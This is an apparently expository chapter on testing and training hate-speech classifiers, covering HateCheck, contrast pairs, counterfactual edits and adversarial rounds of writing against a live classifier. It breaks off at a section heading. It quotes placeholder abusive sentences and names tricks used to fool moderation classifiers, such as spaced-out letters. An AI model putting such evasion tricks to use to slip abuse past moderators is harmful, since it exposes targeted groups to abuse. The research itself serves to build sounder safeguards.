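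Writing the test cases narrowed the coverage further. The team designed each test to isolate one kind of expression, so slurs and swearing are in different tests, although real posts often combine them. Most sentences had to work for all seven groups, so the tests contain little that is specific to one group, such as stereotypes about women. Finally, the team removed the few cases that annotators disagreed on, which had turned out less clear than the writers thought.

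The benefit is that a mistake can be clearly attributed to the classifier. If it flags "No [group] deserves to die", the label is not seriously in doubt. Tests made from real posts rarely have such clear labels. Alexis Palmer and colleagues built one in 2020 that covered reclaimed slurs, among other things, but Röttger and colleagues point out that its annotators disagreed substantially.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how much difficulty this removes. Annotators who labelled real tweets for Tonneau and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.93 for HateCheck. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tweets had three possible labels and very few were hateful. Still, much of the gap probably comes from the texts themselves. Real posts include sly jokes, half-finished arguments and insults between friends, and HateCheck has almost none of these.

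So bad results are more informative than good ones. A classifier that fails on clear cases has a real fault, but one that passes may still do badly on the unclear cases, where moderators probably need the most help. Röttger and colleagues similarly note that a good score shows only that a particular weakness is absent. They recommend using HateCheck as a supplement to real posts.

Some labels may also be less clear than they look. For the reclaimed slurs, the team asked personal acquaintances from the relevant groups, who all considered the uses valid and realistic. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes communities' attitudes towards reclaimed language as varied, and asking a handful of acquaintances could easily miss that variation.

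### Taking the plan to other languages

A year later, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the plan to ten languages in *Multilingual HateCheck*: Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. One native-speaking expert per language wrote the cases, 36,582 in total. The experts started from the English ones but were free to adapt them, and they had to change quite a lot:

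- **Slurs.** The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. This removed one of the most revealing English tests.
- **Spelling.** Swapping two letters makes no sense in Mandarin, so the expert replaced characters with others that sound the same, split them into their parts or spelled them in Latin letters. Arabic got a test for Arabizi, the mix of Latin letters and numbers that people use in chats.
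- **Grammar.** In English, "[group]" fits almost anywhere. In German, the article and sometimes the noun change with gender, number and grammatical case, so each template needed a more specific slot.
- **Targets.** Every language has seven groups, but not the same seven. The Hindi set includes lower-caste people, for example, and the Spanish and Portuguese sets include Indigenous people.

Idioms and swear words also needed inventive replacements, since literal translations would have sounded odd.

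Validation went less smoothly than in English. At least two of the three annotators disagreed with the expert's label on 0.7% of the cases in Italian, 11% in Mandarin and 21% in French. The experts reviewed these cases and removed none, because they concluded that the annotators had nearly always misapplied the guidelines, for instance by marking abuse of a profession as hate.

They may well be right, since the French annotators were crowdworkers, while the English set was labelled by a small team given a week of training and individual feedback. But the experts were judging objections to their own labels. The rule used for the English set would have removed hundreds of French cases. The team published all the annotators' labels, so users can leave out the disputed cases.

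The team trained a multilingual classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, tested it in all ten languages, and found the old weaknesses again. Its accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin, and its accuracy on counter-speech that quotes hate ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish. The Polish figure is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier also missed more hate in Polish than in most of the other languages.

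Versions for particular countries followed. *SGHateCheck* (2024) covers Singapore, with 28 tests for Singlish (the local form of English), 26 for Mandarin and 21 each for Malay and Tamil. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to choose which groups the tests cover, including people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand.

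For SEAHateCheck, language models drafted translations of 655 English templates, and two native speakers per language corrected them. The Indonesian speakers replaced overly literal phrases, removed unsuitable slurs and adjusted the tone. Three native speakers then checked 16,415 of the finished cases, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and found no other problem.

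The team mostly avoided sentences that mix two languages, to keep the contrasts between test cases clear. This again made the test less realistic, since according to Ng and colleagues, people in the region mix languages online all the time, often to avoid detection.

These versions changed the groups and the wording much more than the list of abilities, which still comes largely from interviews with NGO staff in Britain, Germany and the United States. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest new interviews for future versions. Translated English templates are unlikely to cover a form of hate that is common in Thailand but unknown in London.

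### What still fails

Language models that label text from a written instruction have changed test results, but gradually. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates on each HateCheck test for three open-weight models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. All three did worst on counter-speech that quotes hate. Llama-3 got 94% of these cases wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

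Llama-3 misclassified 37% of the negated-hate cases and Flan-T5 22%, down from about 87% for the BERT classifiers of 2020. Llama-3 mostly erred by flagging too much, including 62% of the insults aimed at individuals for reasons unrelated to any group. Mistral also missed a lot of hate, including 42% of the cases that insult a group only by implication.

Ng and colleagues found much the same in Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with F1 scores from 80% in Thai to 89% in Indonesian, while several smaller models scored below 60% in Tagalog. Tagalog was the hardest of the four languages for eight of the twelve models, but Thai was the hardest for the four strongest. Counter-speech and negated hate were again among the tests on which the models did worst. Training the open models on hate speech from social media raised their counter-speech scores in several languages, but often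 left them below the 50% that guessing would give. Posts that quote hate to condemn it were probably rare in the training data.

The strongest current models do far better. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran HateCheck on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. Sol scored 97.6% and Luna 97.4% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful cases. Jev, a cheaper commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers, scored 96.0%. Macro-F1 is harder to inflate than accuracy. A model that flagged everything would score only 41%, the same score an older model got in this comparison.

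These models score almost perfectly on HateCheck as a whole, but they could still have a serious weakness. A macro-F1 of 97.6% means roughly 75 mistakes in 3,728 cases. Scattered mistakes would hardly matter, but if they all concerned negated hate, the model would get more than half of those 133 cases wrong. Paschalides and colleagues don't break the scores down by test, although HateCheck was designed to find specific weaknesses. They also warn that the models may have seen the cases in training, since the whole set has been public for years.

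Reclaimed slurs remain a problem for some specialised moderation models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested three slurs and found that WildGuard, an open model that screens requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Another model assigned largely the same categories of harm to reclaimed and derogatory uses. Commercial moderation services also flag harmless text and miss hateful text, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit that covered hate against particular groups and variations in its phrasing.

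Results on real posts are much lower. With the same method, Sol scored 77.6% on posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and 68.2% on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Part of the gap comes from the labels, not from the difference between invented and real abuse. A far smaller model scored 80.1% on the same comments, so Sol probably interpreted most of them correctly but applied a different threshold for abuse than the annotators did.

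Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. It scored at least 80% on held-back comments but only 27% on HateCheck, where a classifier that flags nothing would score 24%. When they trained it on text that people had written to fool classifiers, it scored 84.5% on HateCheck. Invented texts may resemble each other more than they resemble real posts, but the second training set also contained a much higher share of hate, which would make any classifier more likely to flag text.

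Hateful posts are still hard to distinguish from merely offensive ones, even for the best models. When Sol sorted the Twitter and Gab posts into hateful, offensive and normal, it labelled 42% of the offensive ones as hateful. HateCheck covers this distinction only in its simplest form, with insults that clearly have nothing to do with a protected group.

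## Writing pairs that differ by a small edit and carry opposite labels

Many of HateCheck's harmless cases are minimally edited versions of hateful ones. Researchers can make contrast pairs like these from any text, including real posts. Some use the pairs to test classifiers and others to train them, but so far the pairs have been more dependable for testing.

### Why a small edit is informative

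Suppose many abusive messages in a classifier's training data complain about [group] moving into a neighbourhood, and the classifier has learned to treat the word "neighbourhood" as a sign of abuse. It correctly flags "[Group] make this neighbourhood worse", but it also wrongly flags "[Group] make this neighbourhood better". A classifier that relies on a word found in both texts gives both the same label, so it always gets one of them wrong.

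An ordinary test set can easily miss this mistake, as it did with the football tweets. If the collection contains nothing positive about a neighbourhood, the shortcut never lowers the classifier's score.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, explain the idea by picturing every possible text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. The correct labels divide this space into regions, and a classifier has to learn the boundaries between them. Collected data leaves large gaps in the space, so a classifier can learn a boundary that is far too simple and still score well on the collected texts.

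Nobody can fill all the gaps, but researchers can take one text, x, and explore its surroundings. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all texts x′ within a small distance ε of x, together with their correct labels y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that the label differs from that of x. A contrast pair is the smallest useful version, with one original and one edit. The formula doesn't specify how to measure d, the distance between two sentences. Gardner and colleagues rely on expert judgement, so in practice the person who writes an edit decides whether it is small.

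They recommend that a dataset's makers write the edits themselves, since the makers know best what it is meant to test. They also advise against checking a classifier's output while writing the edits, because the edits would then target that classifier's quirks. They tried this on ten datasets, none of them about abuse. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000.

Models that were close to the best at the time scored between 5 and 26 percentage points lower on the edits than on the originals in all ten datasets. To check whether the edits were simply harder, the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using edits that someone else had written. They did equally well on original and edited film reviews (about 94%). Their largest drop was 7 points, on a set of reading questions where the model dropped 15. Difficulty therefore explains some of the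 model's drop on that set, but not most of it.

### How to write a pair

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick an original, preferably a real message from a test set, so that the pair keeps some of its natural wording.
2. Decide what to change, such as the target or the sentiment.
3. Make the smallest edit that truly flips the label.
4. Read the result as if it were a post, and rewrite it if nobody would post it.
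5. Show it to someone who has seen neither the original nor the intended label. If that person labels it differently, fix the pair or drop it.

These are mild examples of the main kinds of edit:

| What changes | Abusive text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "[Group] should be banned from this park" | "Motorbikes should be banned from this park" |
| Sentiment | "It's awful having [group] next door" | "It's lovely having [group] next door" |
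| Negation | "[Group] are a danger to this town" | "[Group] are not a danger to this town" |
| Quotation | "[Group] can't be trusted" | "'[Group] can't be trusted' is a rotten thing to say" |
| Speaker | "You [group] can't cook" | "We [group] can't cook" |

Changing the speaker is the riskiest of these edits because the label depends on who is writing, which the reader can infer only from the word "we". Some readers would also find the joke demeaning no matter who told it.

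Changing the target can also fail to flip the label if the dataset covers all abusive language and not only hate speech. In such a dataset, "[Group] are useless" and "Plumbers are useless" may both be labelled abusive.

The dataset that Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) present in *Learning from the Worst* includes about 15,000 edits. They told annotators to write realistic edits that clearly deserved the new label and varied in target, type and method. Annotators also had to change as little as possible while meeting those requirements. Many edits changed the target or the sentiment, negated an attack, or quoted hate to comment on it.

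One other annotator checked each edit, but they saw the intended label and marked it as correct or incorrect. Agreeing with a label is easier than arriving at it independently. After finishing the paper, the team noticed 18 edits with the same recorded label as their originals. That is a tiny number, but it leaves out edits whose recorded label is wrong, such as a text that is still harmful but listed as harmless.

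### Scoring both texts together

Accuracy treats the two texts in a pair as separate cases. Pair consistency is stricter, because it counts only the pairs in which the classifier gets both right:

pair consistency = pairs with both labels correct / all pairs

Take 100 pairs and a classifier that labels 90% of the originals and 60% of the edits correctly. Its average accuracy is 75%, which sounds respectable. But it got 40 edits wrong, so it can have at most 60 fully correct pairs. If the ten originals it got wrong belong to ten other pairs, only 50 are left. Its consistency is therefore between 50% and 60%:

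pair consistency = accuracy on originals + accuracy on edits − 100% + share of pairs with both labels wrong

The last term is usually small when there are only two labels. To get both texts wrong, a classifier has to give them different labels but the wrong way round, calling the attack harmless and the harmless version an attack. A classifier that doesn't respond to the edit gives both texts the same label, so it gets exactly one wrong. Consistency therefore tends to be near the bottom of its possible range. When Gardner and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews, it scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits. Its consistency was about 78%, the lowest those two scores allow.

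A classifier that only looks for a word shared by both texts in a pair always gets one right and one wrong, so its average accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Tossing a coin for each text would also give 50% accuracy, but 25% consistency. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the two, but a consistency well below 25% is strong evidence that the classifier is ignoring the edits.

High consistency is less informative because it shows only that the classifier correctly labels the edits somebody thought of, and nobody can write every possible edit of a text.

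### Training on edited reviews and tweets

Training on contrast pairs might remove the shortcuts they can expose. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried this with film reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote about 2,400 reviews to reverse their sentiment. They had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Researchers call the originals and edits together counterfactually augmented data, because each edit shows how the text would have read with the other label.

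A simple classifier that weighs individual words was trained on 1,707 of the original reviews. It correctly labeled 80% of the original reviews it had not seen but only 51% of edited ones, about the same as guessing. Among other things, it had learned that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The editors had no reason to change these words, so when the original and edited reviews were combined, each word appeared about equally often under both labels and was no longer a useful clue.

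A classifier trained on both originals and edits scored 84% on originals and 87% on edits. One trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 85% and 54%. Including edits also raised BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80% to 85% on Amazon product reviews and from 79% to 83% on tweets, compared with training on the same number of unedited film reviews.

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, used the same method for sexism. They first relabelled existing data, including 678 tweets labelled sexist in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet, using definitions based on psychologists' questionnaires about attitudes to women and men. Only 278 of the 678 still counted as sexist. The team also collected new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They removed the phrase before labelling because a pilot showed that it made annotators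 expect sexism.

Crowdworkers then edited the sexist texts until they were no longer sexist but still made sense. In one example, a claim that women are usually less smart than men becomes a claim that they are usually less tall. The team paid 20 cents per edit and 6 cents per label. It collected about 2,250 edits of 1,300 texts, had them labelled in the same way as the originals, and discarded the 2.3% that annotators still found sexist.

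The annotators agreed more on the edits than on the originals. For sexist content, chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 on the edits and 0.62 on the originals. The editors aimed for a clear label, so a classifier's score on their edits, like its score on HateCheck, measures its performance on clear cases more than on doubtful ones.

For the test, Samory and colleagues kept the sexist texts and replaced all the harmless ones with sexist texts edited to be harmless. A word-based classifier's F1 fell from around 90% on the unedited test to below 70% on the edited one. The unedited test was easy, because labeling every text with a gendered word as sexist gave a macro-F1 of 73% on the older tweets with their original labels.

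The team then replaced half of the harmless training texts with edited texts, keeping the total the same. Classifiers trained this way did at least as well on edited texts, and often better, while their scores on unedited texts did not drop. The word-based classifier also relied less on coincidences in the data. Before the change, one of its best signs of a harmless tweet was "Kat", the name of a woman on television whom many users had insulted in ways that weren't sexist. Afterwards, its best signs were more general words, such as "people" and "kid".

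The crowdworkers only turned sexist texts into harmless ones, so in the edited test every harmless text was an edit and every sexist text was an original. A classifier trained on edits could gain some points just by recognising edited writing. This is quite possible, since BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77% of the time in experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. *SALAD* (2025) avoids the problem by having a language model edit in both directions, from sexist to non-sexist and the reverse.

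Testing on unedited tweets from elsewhere also rules out this explanation, and the edits still helped. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT on these sexism tweets, and separately on hate speech written by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators. They compared training with and without edits on equal amounts of data. For sexism, the edits lowered macro-F1 from 84% to 81% on tweets from the same collection but raised it from 56% to 66% on an outside dataset. For hate speech, the edits lowered macro-F1 from 98% to 93% on similar texts and raised it from 63% to 66% on outside ones.

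The classifier had probably earned some of the lost points by relying on words that don't indicate sexism. When the researchers trained a word-based classifier on the unedited sexism data, "football" was among its 20 most important words.

### More false alarms about harmless remarks

Training on edits can also create a new shortcut. Sen and colleagues sorted the edits using word lists and found that 79% of those for sexism changed a gendered word. Removing the reference to women is often the quickest way to make a sexist sentence harmless. But if editors keep doing this, gendered words become rarer in the harmless texts and remain common in the sexist ones. A classifier trained on these texts may then learn to treat any mention of women as a sign of sexism.

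Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, checked whether this happened. They tested classifiers on outside tweets that mention women, men or protected groups, and on HateCheck. These are the results for BERT:

| Test texts | Training data | Macro-F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Abusive texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism: tweets with gendered words | originals only | 57% | 16% | 64% |
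| Sexism: tweets with gendered words | originals and edits | 65% | 37% | 33% |
| Sexism: HateCheck cases with gendered words | originals only | 49% | 32% | 57% |
| Sexism: HateCheck cases with gendered words | originals and edits | 53% | 49% | 41% |
| Hate speech: tweets with identity terms | originals only | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech: tweets with identity terms | originals and edits | 65% | 43% | 24% |
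| Hate speech: all HateCheck cases | originals only | 67% | 24% | 35% |
| Hate speech: all HateCheck cases | originals and edits | 88% | 8% | 13% |

Macro-F1 rose in all four tests, but in three of them the classifier also flagged more harmless texts, which macro-F1 alone does not show. In the test on sexist tweets, the share of harmless texts flagged more than doubled. These errors often harm the people the classifier is supposed to protect, such as a woman describing harassment she has experienced.

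Part of the increase may just come from the classifiers flagging more text in general, since they also missed much less abuse. A stricter cut-off might undo some of the increase, but the classifiers would then miss more abuse.

The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where false alarms fell from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues think this is because many of the hate speech edits changed emotional words instead of the group, which would teach a classifier that "I adore [group]" is harmless. The drop may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, since Vidgen helped to create both the training data and HateCheck.

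The researchers also compared kinds of edit. On HateCheck, classifiers trained only on edits that changed gendered words or identity terms produced the most false alarms. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds, such as adding a negation, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

### Edits by people and by language models

Writing thousands of edits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of human and automated edits for abuse in *People Make Better Edits*. They took the sexism and hate speech data from the earlier studies, which already had human edits, and generated new edits with three language models: the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the smaller open model Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a version of the much older GPT-2 made for rewriting sentences. They then trained classifiers on each kind of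 edit and tested them on several outside datasets.

For hate speech, people's edits worked best and ChatGPT's came fairly close. For sexism, a mixture of edits by people and all three models worked best. Edits by Flan-T5 or Polyjuice alone gave poor results.

The main reason was that many of the models' edits did not flip the label. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per model for each task without looking at the originals. Overall, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits kept their old label. For ChatGPT the figures were 14% and 42%, so the other two models averaged about 79% and 84%. Flan-T5, for example, changed a sentence saying that men are more willing than women to take risks into one saying that they are less willing, which reverses the stereotype but still makes a sweeping claim about the sexes.

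The models also changed either too little or too much. People changed an average of 2.4 words per text for sexism and 6.7 for hate speech. Polyjuice changed fewer than two in both cases, often too few to make a difference, while ChatGPT changed 12 and 15.

The comparison is less fair to the models than the title suggests, because it is partly between checked and unchecked edits. Samory's and Vidgen's teams had already checked the human edits and removed bad ones, while Sen and colleagues used the models' edits for training without checking them. They did this on purpose, because avoiding manual checks is a large part of the appeal of automation. Throwing out ChatGPT's failed edits might have closed much of the remaining gap.

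Edits that fail to flip the label do even more harm in a test set than in training data. Suppose 42% of the edits in a test set leave the true label unchanged, but the gold labels record them as flipped. A classifier that labelled every text correctly would then have a pair consistency of only 58%, and developers might spend weeks trying to fix the classifier when the errors are in the gold labels.

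*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second language model can check the labels, comparing 15 automatic judges with 90 human readers on news items, film reviews and pairs of sentences. For film reviews, the readers thought that between 42% and 73% of the edits had flipped the label, depending on how the edits were made, and the judges' figures were typically 20 to 30 percentage points higher. On the other two tasks, the judges' figures were mostly too low. Even the best kind of judge, an unrelated model without special training on the dataset, was off by an average of 23 points.

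The human readers sometimes disagreed with each other too (kappa was 0.55), so some of these edits were probably unclear to everyone. None of the texts was about abuse, where agreement is often harder to reach.

In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edit repeatedly in response to feedback. This roughly doubled the rate of successful label flips compared with methods that make a single attempt, but the edits were larger and took much longer to produce. *Labels or Input?* (2025) applies label-flipping edits to images by making harmless versions of hateful memes. Human raters scored these well overall but found faults in a small share.

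Current language models would probably write better edits than the ChatGPT of 2023, since the best ones label nearly all HateCheck cases correctly. But writing a good edit is harder than labelling one, and a person can check a short text in a few seconds. Having a model write the drafts and people label them blind would save most of the work and catch most of the failures.

### When the same edits keep coming back

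Writers who produce hundreds of edits fall into habits, and a classifier can learn these habits instead of what makes a text abusive. For example, if every harmless edit in the training data contains "not" and few of the abusive texts do, the classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign that a text is harmless. It will then label "[Group] are not a danger" correctly but miss the abuse in "[Group] are not welcome here".

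Something similar has happened in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares a model trained on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them crowdworkers' edits, with a model trained on equally many ordinary pairs. The edits gave no advantage on outside data, and they made the model worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to each sentence, which doesn't change the meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradiction.

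The edited data was also less varied, with about 70% as many different short phrases as the ordinary data. This is hard to avoid, because an edit repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues conclude that such edits have no obvious value for training if they cost as much as new examples, but are still useful for testing.

That seems to contradict the gains on film reviews and abuse. One possible explanation is that abuse datasets have unusually misleading coincidences, such as three accounts writing most of the abuse. More tweets from the same search would repeat these coincidences, while edits break them up.

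Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer another explanation, based on a simple mathematical model in which each text has some genuine signals of the label and some accidental ones. If editors change all the genuine signals whenever they flip a label, training on the edits teaches the classifier to ignore the accidental ones. But if editors change only some of the genuine signals, the classifier learns to ignore the rest too, because they stay the same when the label changes, just as the accidental ones do.

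Training on edits can then be worse than not using them. In the model, this happens when the signals that editors change make up less than about 77% of the total strength of the genuine signals (measured by their squared size). The figure depends on convenient assumptions, such as the genuine and accidental signals being equally strong. Even so, covering half the ways of expressing abuse may not bring half the benefit.

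Their experiments on natural language inference are consistent with this. A model trained on edits that only insert words got 79% of new insertions right. On edits involving negation, it got 55% right, while a model trained on ordinary data got 69%. Accuracy on outside data rose when they added more kinds of edit while keeping the amount of training data fixed.

Negation may account for only a minority of label-flipping edits in abuse datasets. Sen and colleagues found in 2021 that only 10% of the sexism edits and 16% of the hate speech edits involved negation. It was far more common to change gendered words in the sexism edits and emotional words in the hate speech edits (55%).

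The best remedy is to use each kind of edit in both directions. A team that uses "not" to make a sentence harmless, as in "[Group] are not a danger", should also use it to make one abusive, by turning "[Group] are welcome here" into "[Group] are not welcome here". Examples that quote abuse should sometimes agree with it, as in "'[Group] can't be trusted' is exactly right". Counting how often each common word appears under each label takes a few minutes and shows which words are too closely tied to one label.

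Gardner and colleagues also recommend recording each edit's type while writing it. A team can then report consistency separately for each type, such as negation or quotation, which makes a bad score on a rare type easier to notice when the score on a common type is good.

### Small edits and natural text

The smallest edit is often not the most natural one. Someone who has to make "[Group] should go back where they came from" harmless can change one word and get "Parcels should go back where they came from." The label is clear, but nobody talks about parcels like that. People do say "Nobody should tell [group] to go back where they came from," but that edit changes more words.

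There are often many ways to flip a label with a small edit. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two editors, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. The overlap was larger (42%) in reviews of up to 50 words, which suggests that writers have fewer options in short texts, which include most abusive posts.

Some researchers no longer use small edits for training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, keeping them similar to the originals but with more varied and natural wording. Training on these rewrites improved results both on data like the training set and on data from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on edits by people. This fits the finding that variety matters, and training examples don't need to isolate the exact word that changes the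 label.

Freer rewriting makes the text more realistic, but larger rewrites are more of a problem in a test because they make the pair somewhat less informative. If a classifier gets a pair wrong when only one word has changed, the cause is fairly clear, but when 15 words have changed, any of them could be responsible. A larger rewrite may also remove the word the classifier was relying on, which lets a classifier with a bad shortcut pass.

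Vidgen and colleagues make a sensible compromise by putting realism and a clear label ahead of making the fewest changes. A team with enough time could write two harmless versions of each abusive text, one with the smallest possible edit and one that sounds like a real post, and score the classifier on each set separately. A classifier that labels the natural versions correctly but fails on the smallest edits may be relying on words that the longer rewrites removed. If it does the opposite, it has probably learned to recognise the edits.

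## Writing against a live classifier in repeated rounds

Gardner and colleagues wanted people to write edits without looking at a classifier's output. In adversarial writing, by contrast, people see immediately whether a text has fooled the classifier and use the result to decide what to try next.

### How a round works

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used this method for offensive language, and later teams extended it. A typical version runs like this:

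1. Developers train a classifier on existing data.
2. Writers submit texts together with the label they consider correct, and see whether the classifier agrees.
3. Other people check the writers' labels.
4. Developers add the new texts to the training data and retrain the classifier.
5. Writers start again with the retrained classifier.

Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write only offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. They averaged 4.56 points against the first classifier, a version of BERT trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The average had fallen to 1.6 by the third round.

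It rose again to 2.89 when the workers wrote replies within a conversation, because a reply can be harmless on its own but insulting in context. For example, one worker wrote "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who loved reading. The best classifier's F1 on these replies was 66% with the preceding messages and 59% without them.

Checking the labels matters more here than in ordinary data collection. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of texts correctly and writers mislabel 5%. Out of 1,000 texts, the classifier misclassifies about 48 of the 950 that writers labeled correctly. It also correctly classifies about 48 of the 50 that writers mislabeled, so it disagrees with the writers on those too. Half of the texts that seem to fool the classifier are therefore the writers' mistakes, and this share grows as classifiers improve.

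### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen and colleagues built their dataset in four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021. They employed 20 trained annotators, ten for twelve weeks and ten for the last four. All had seen other people targeted by online abuse, and 55% had been targets themselves. The annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

The first classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 existing datasets. In round one, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool it. Half of the entries from round two on, about 15,000, were label-flipping edits, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's response.

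| Round | Entries | What was new | Fooled the classifier: all | Hateful entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | free writing | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | assigned tricks, edits | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | real hate as inspiration, no templates | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | a target group for each annotator | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's text swaps the rates for hateful and harmless entries in rounds one and four. Round one had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, and only the order shown here gives an overall rate of 54.7%. Harmless entries were therefore more likely than hateful ones to fool the classifier in round one, but less likely in the last two rounds.

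The falling rate is only a rough measure of the classifier's progress. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the annotators got better at their job, which hides some of the improvement. But the rate may also have fallen for other reasons. From round two on, it seems to include the edits, which annotators could not test on the classifier first, and new rules on realism prevented some easy tricks.

Scores on a fixed set of texts are easier to interpret. On test entries from round four, the four successive classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 61%, 61%, 75% and 76%. Nearly all the gain came with the third classifier, the first trained on entries from round two. A classifier trained only on round two also scored 75% on this test, compared with 70% for one trained only on round four. Round two introduced edits and a wider range of tricks, so the variety of the text may have mattered more than the number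 of rounds.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth. On the harmless cases, it rose from two-thirds for the second classifier to 93% for the fourth. But HateCheck isn't a fully independent test, because the tricks assigned in round two exploit many of the weaknesses it tests for. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, 21 texts appear in both HateCheck and the data from the rounds. That is only about 0.6% of HateCheck, so copying explains little of the gain. However, two collections of sentences invented to target the same weaknesses can be very similar even if they have no sentences in common.

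### Templates, assigned tricks and real hate sites

In round two, some annotators used templates such as "[Group] are [insult]". They told the researchers that templates helped them cover many groups and raised their success rate. Once a sentence had fooled the classifier, they could fool it several more times by changing the group. The researchers banned templates because the resulting entries were easy for a classifier to learn and added little variety.

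Each annotator received some of 22 strategies, ten for hateful text and twelve for harmless text. For example, they might start with something neutral and undermine it in the next clause, put spaces between the letters of a word, or insult an object, as in "this cup is totally rubbish". Some annotators tried so hard to fit the strategy that they wrote things nobody would post, and the researchers then put more emphasis on realism in the guidelines.

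In round three, annotators looked for real hateful content online and used it as inspiration, making at least one substantial change to each text. In round four, each annotator also focused on one target group, reading forums hostile to it and looking for harmless texts that were difficult to classify, such as neutral discussions of the group. These steps probably made the entries more realistic, but Vidgen and colleagues didn't compare them with a sample of real posts.

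### Why the checkers began to disagree

Agreement between the people who checked the original entries fell at the same time, with Krippendorff's alpha dropping from 0.815 in round two to 0.55 in round three and 0.52 in round four. Greater realism could explain this, but the hate also became subtler. The share of hateful entries classed as "animosity", meaning implicit or mocking abuse, rose from 15% to 24% and then 29%, and people tend to disagree more about this kind of abuse.

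The increase in animosity is too small to explain most of the fall in agreement. If the labels are split about evenly, an alpha of 0.815 means two checkers disagree on roughly 9% of entries, and 0.55 means they disagree on roughly 22%. Over the same period, animosity rose only from 8% to 12% of all entries, including harmless ones. Even if the checkers had split evenly on every additional animosity entry, disagreement would have risen by two or three percentage points, not 13. Between rounds three and four, animosity increased again but agreement barely changed.

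So other kinds of entry probably became harder to judge too, partly because they were more realistic. The templates had gone, and a templated sentence such as "[Group] are useless" is stiff but leaves little doubt about its label. Texts modelled on forum posts came without the surrounding thread, which might have made their meaning clear. The newer annotators, who joined for the last four weeks, may also have applied the guidelines less consistently.

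An alpha of 0.52 is close to the kappa of 0.50 that Tonneau and colleagues' annotators reached on authentic tweets. This is weak evidence that the entries had become more like real posts, because annotators can also disagree about badly written text.

Researchers can keep annotator agreement high by ruling out doubtful cases. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) told the writers of a German dataset of 10,996 examples to avoid the grey area in the study's definition of hate speech. After the first round, they also asked writers who quoted hate to hint at their own view of it. Kappa was 0.83 in the first round and between 0.89 and 0.99 in later rounds. The second rule made the labels more reliable but the examples somewhat less realistic, because real users often quote something hateful without making their own view clear.

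### When a classifier recognises the writer

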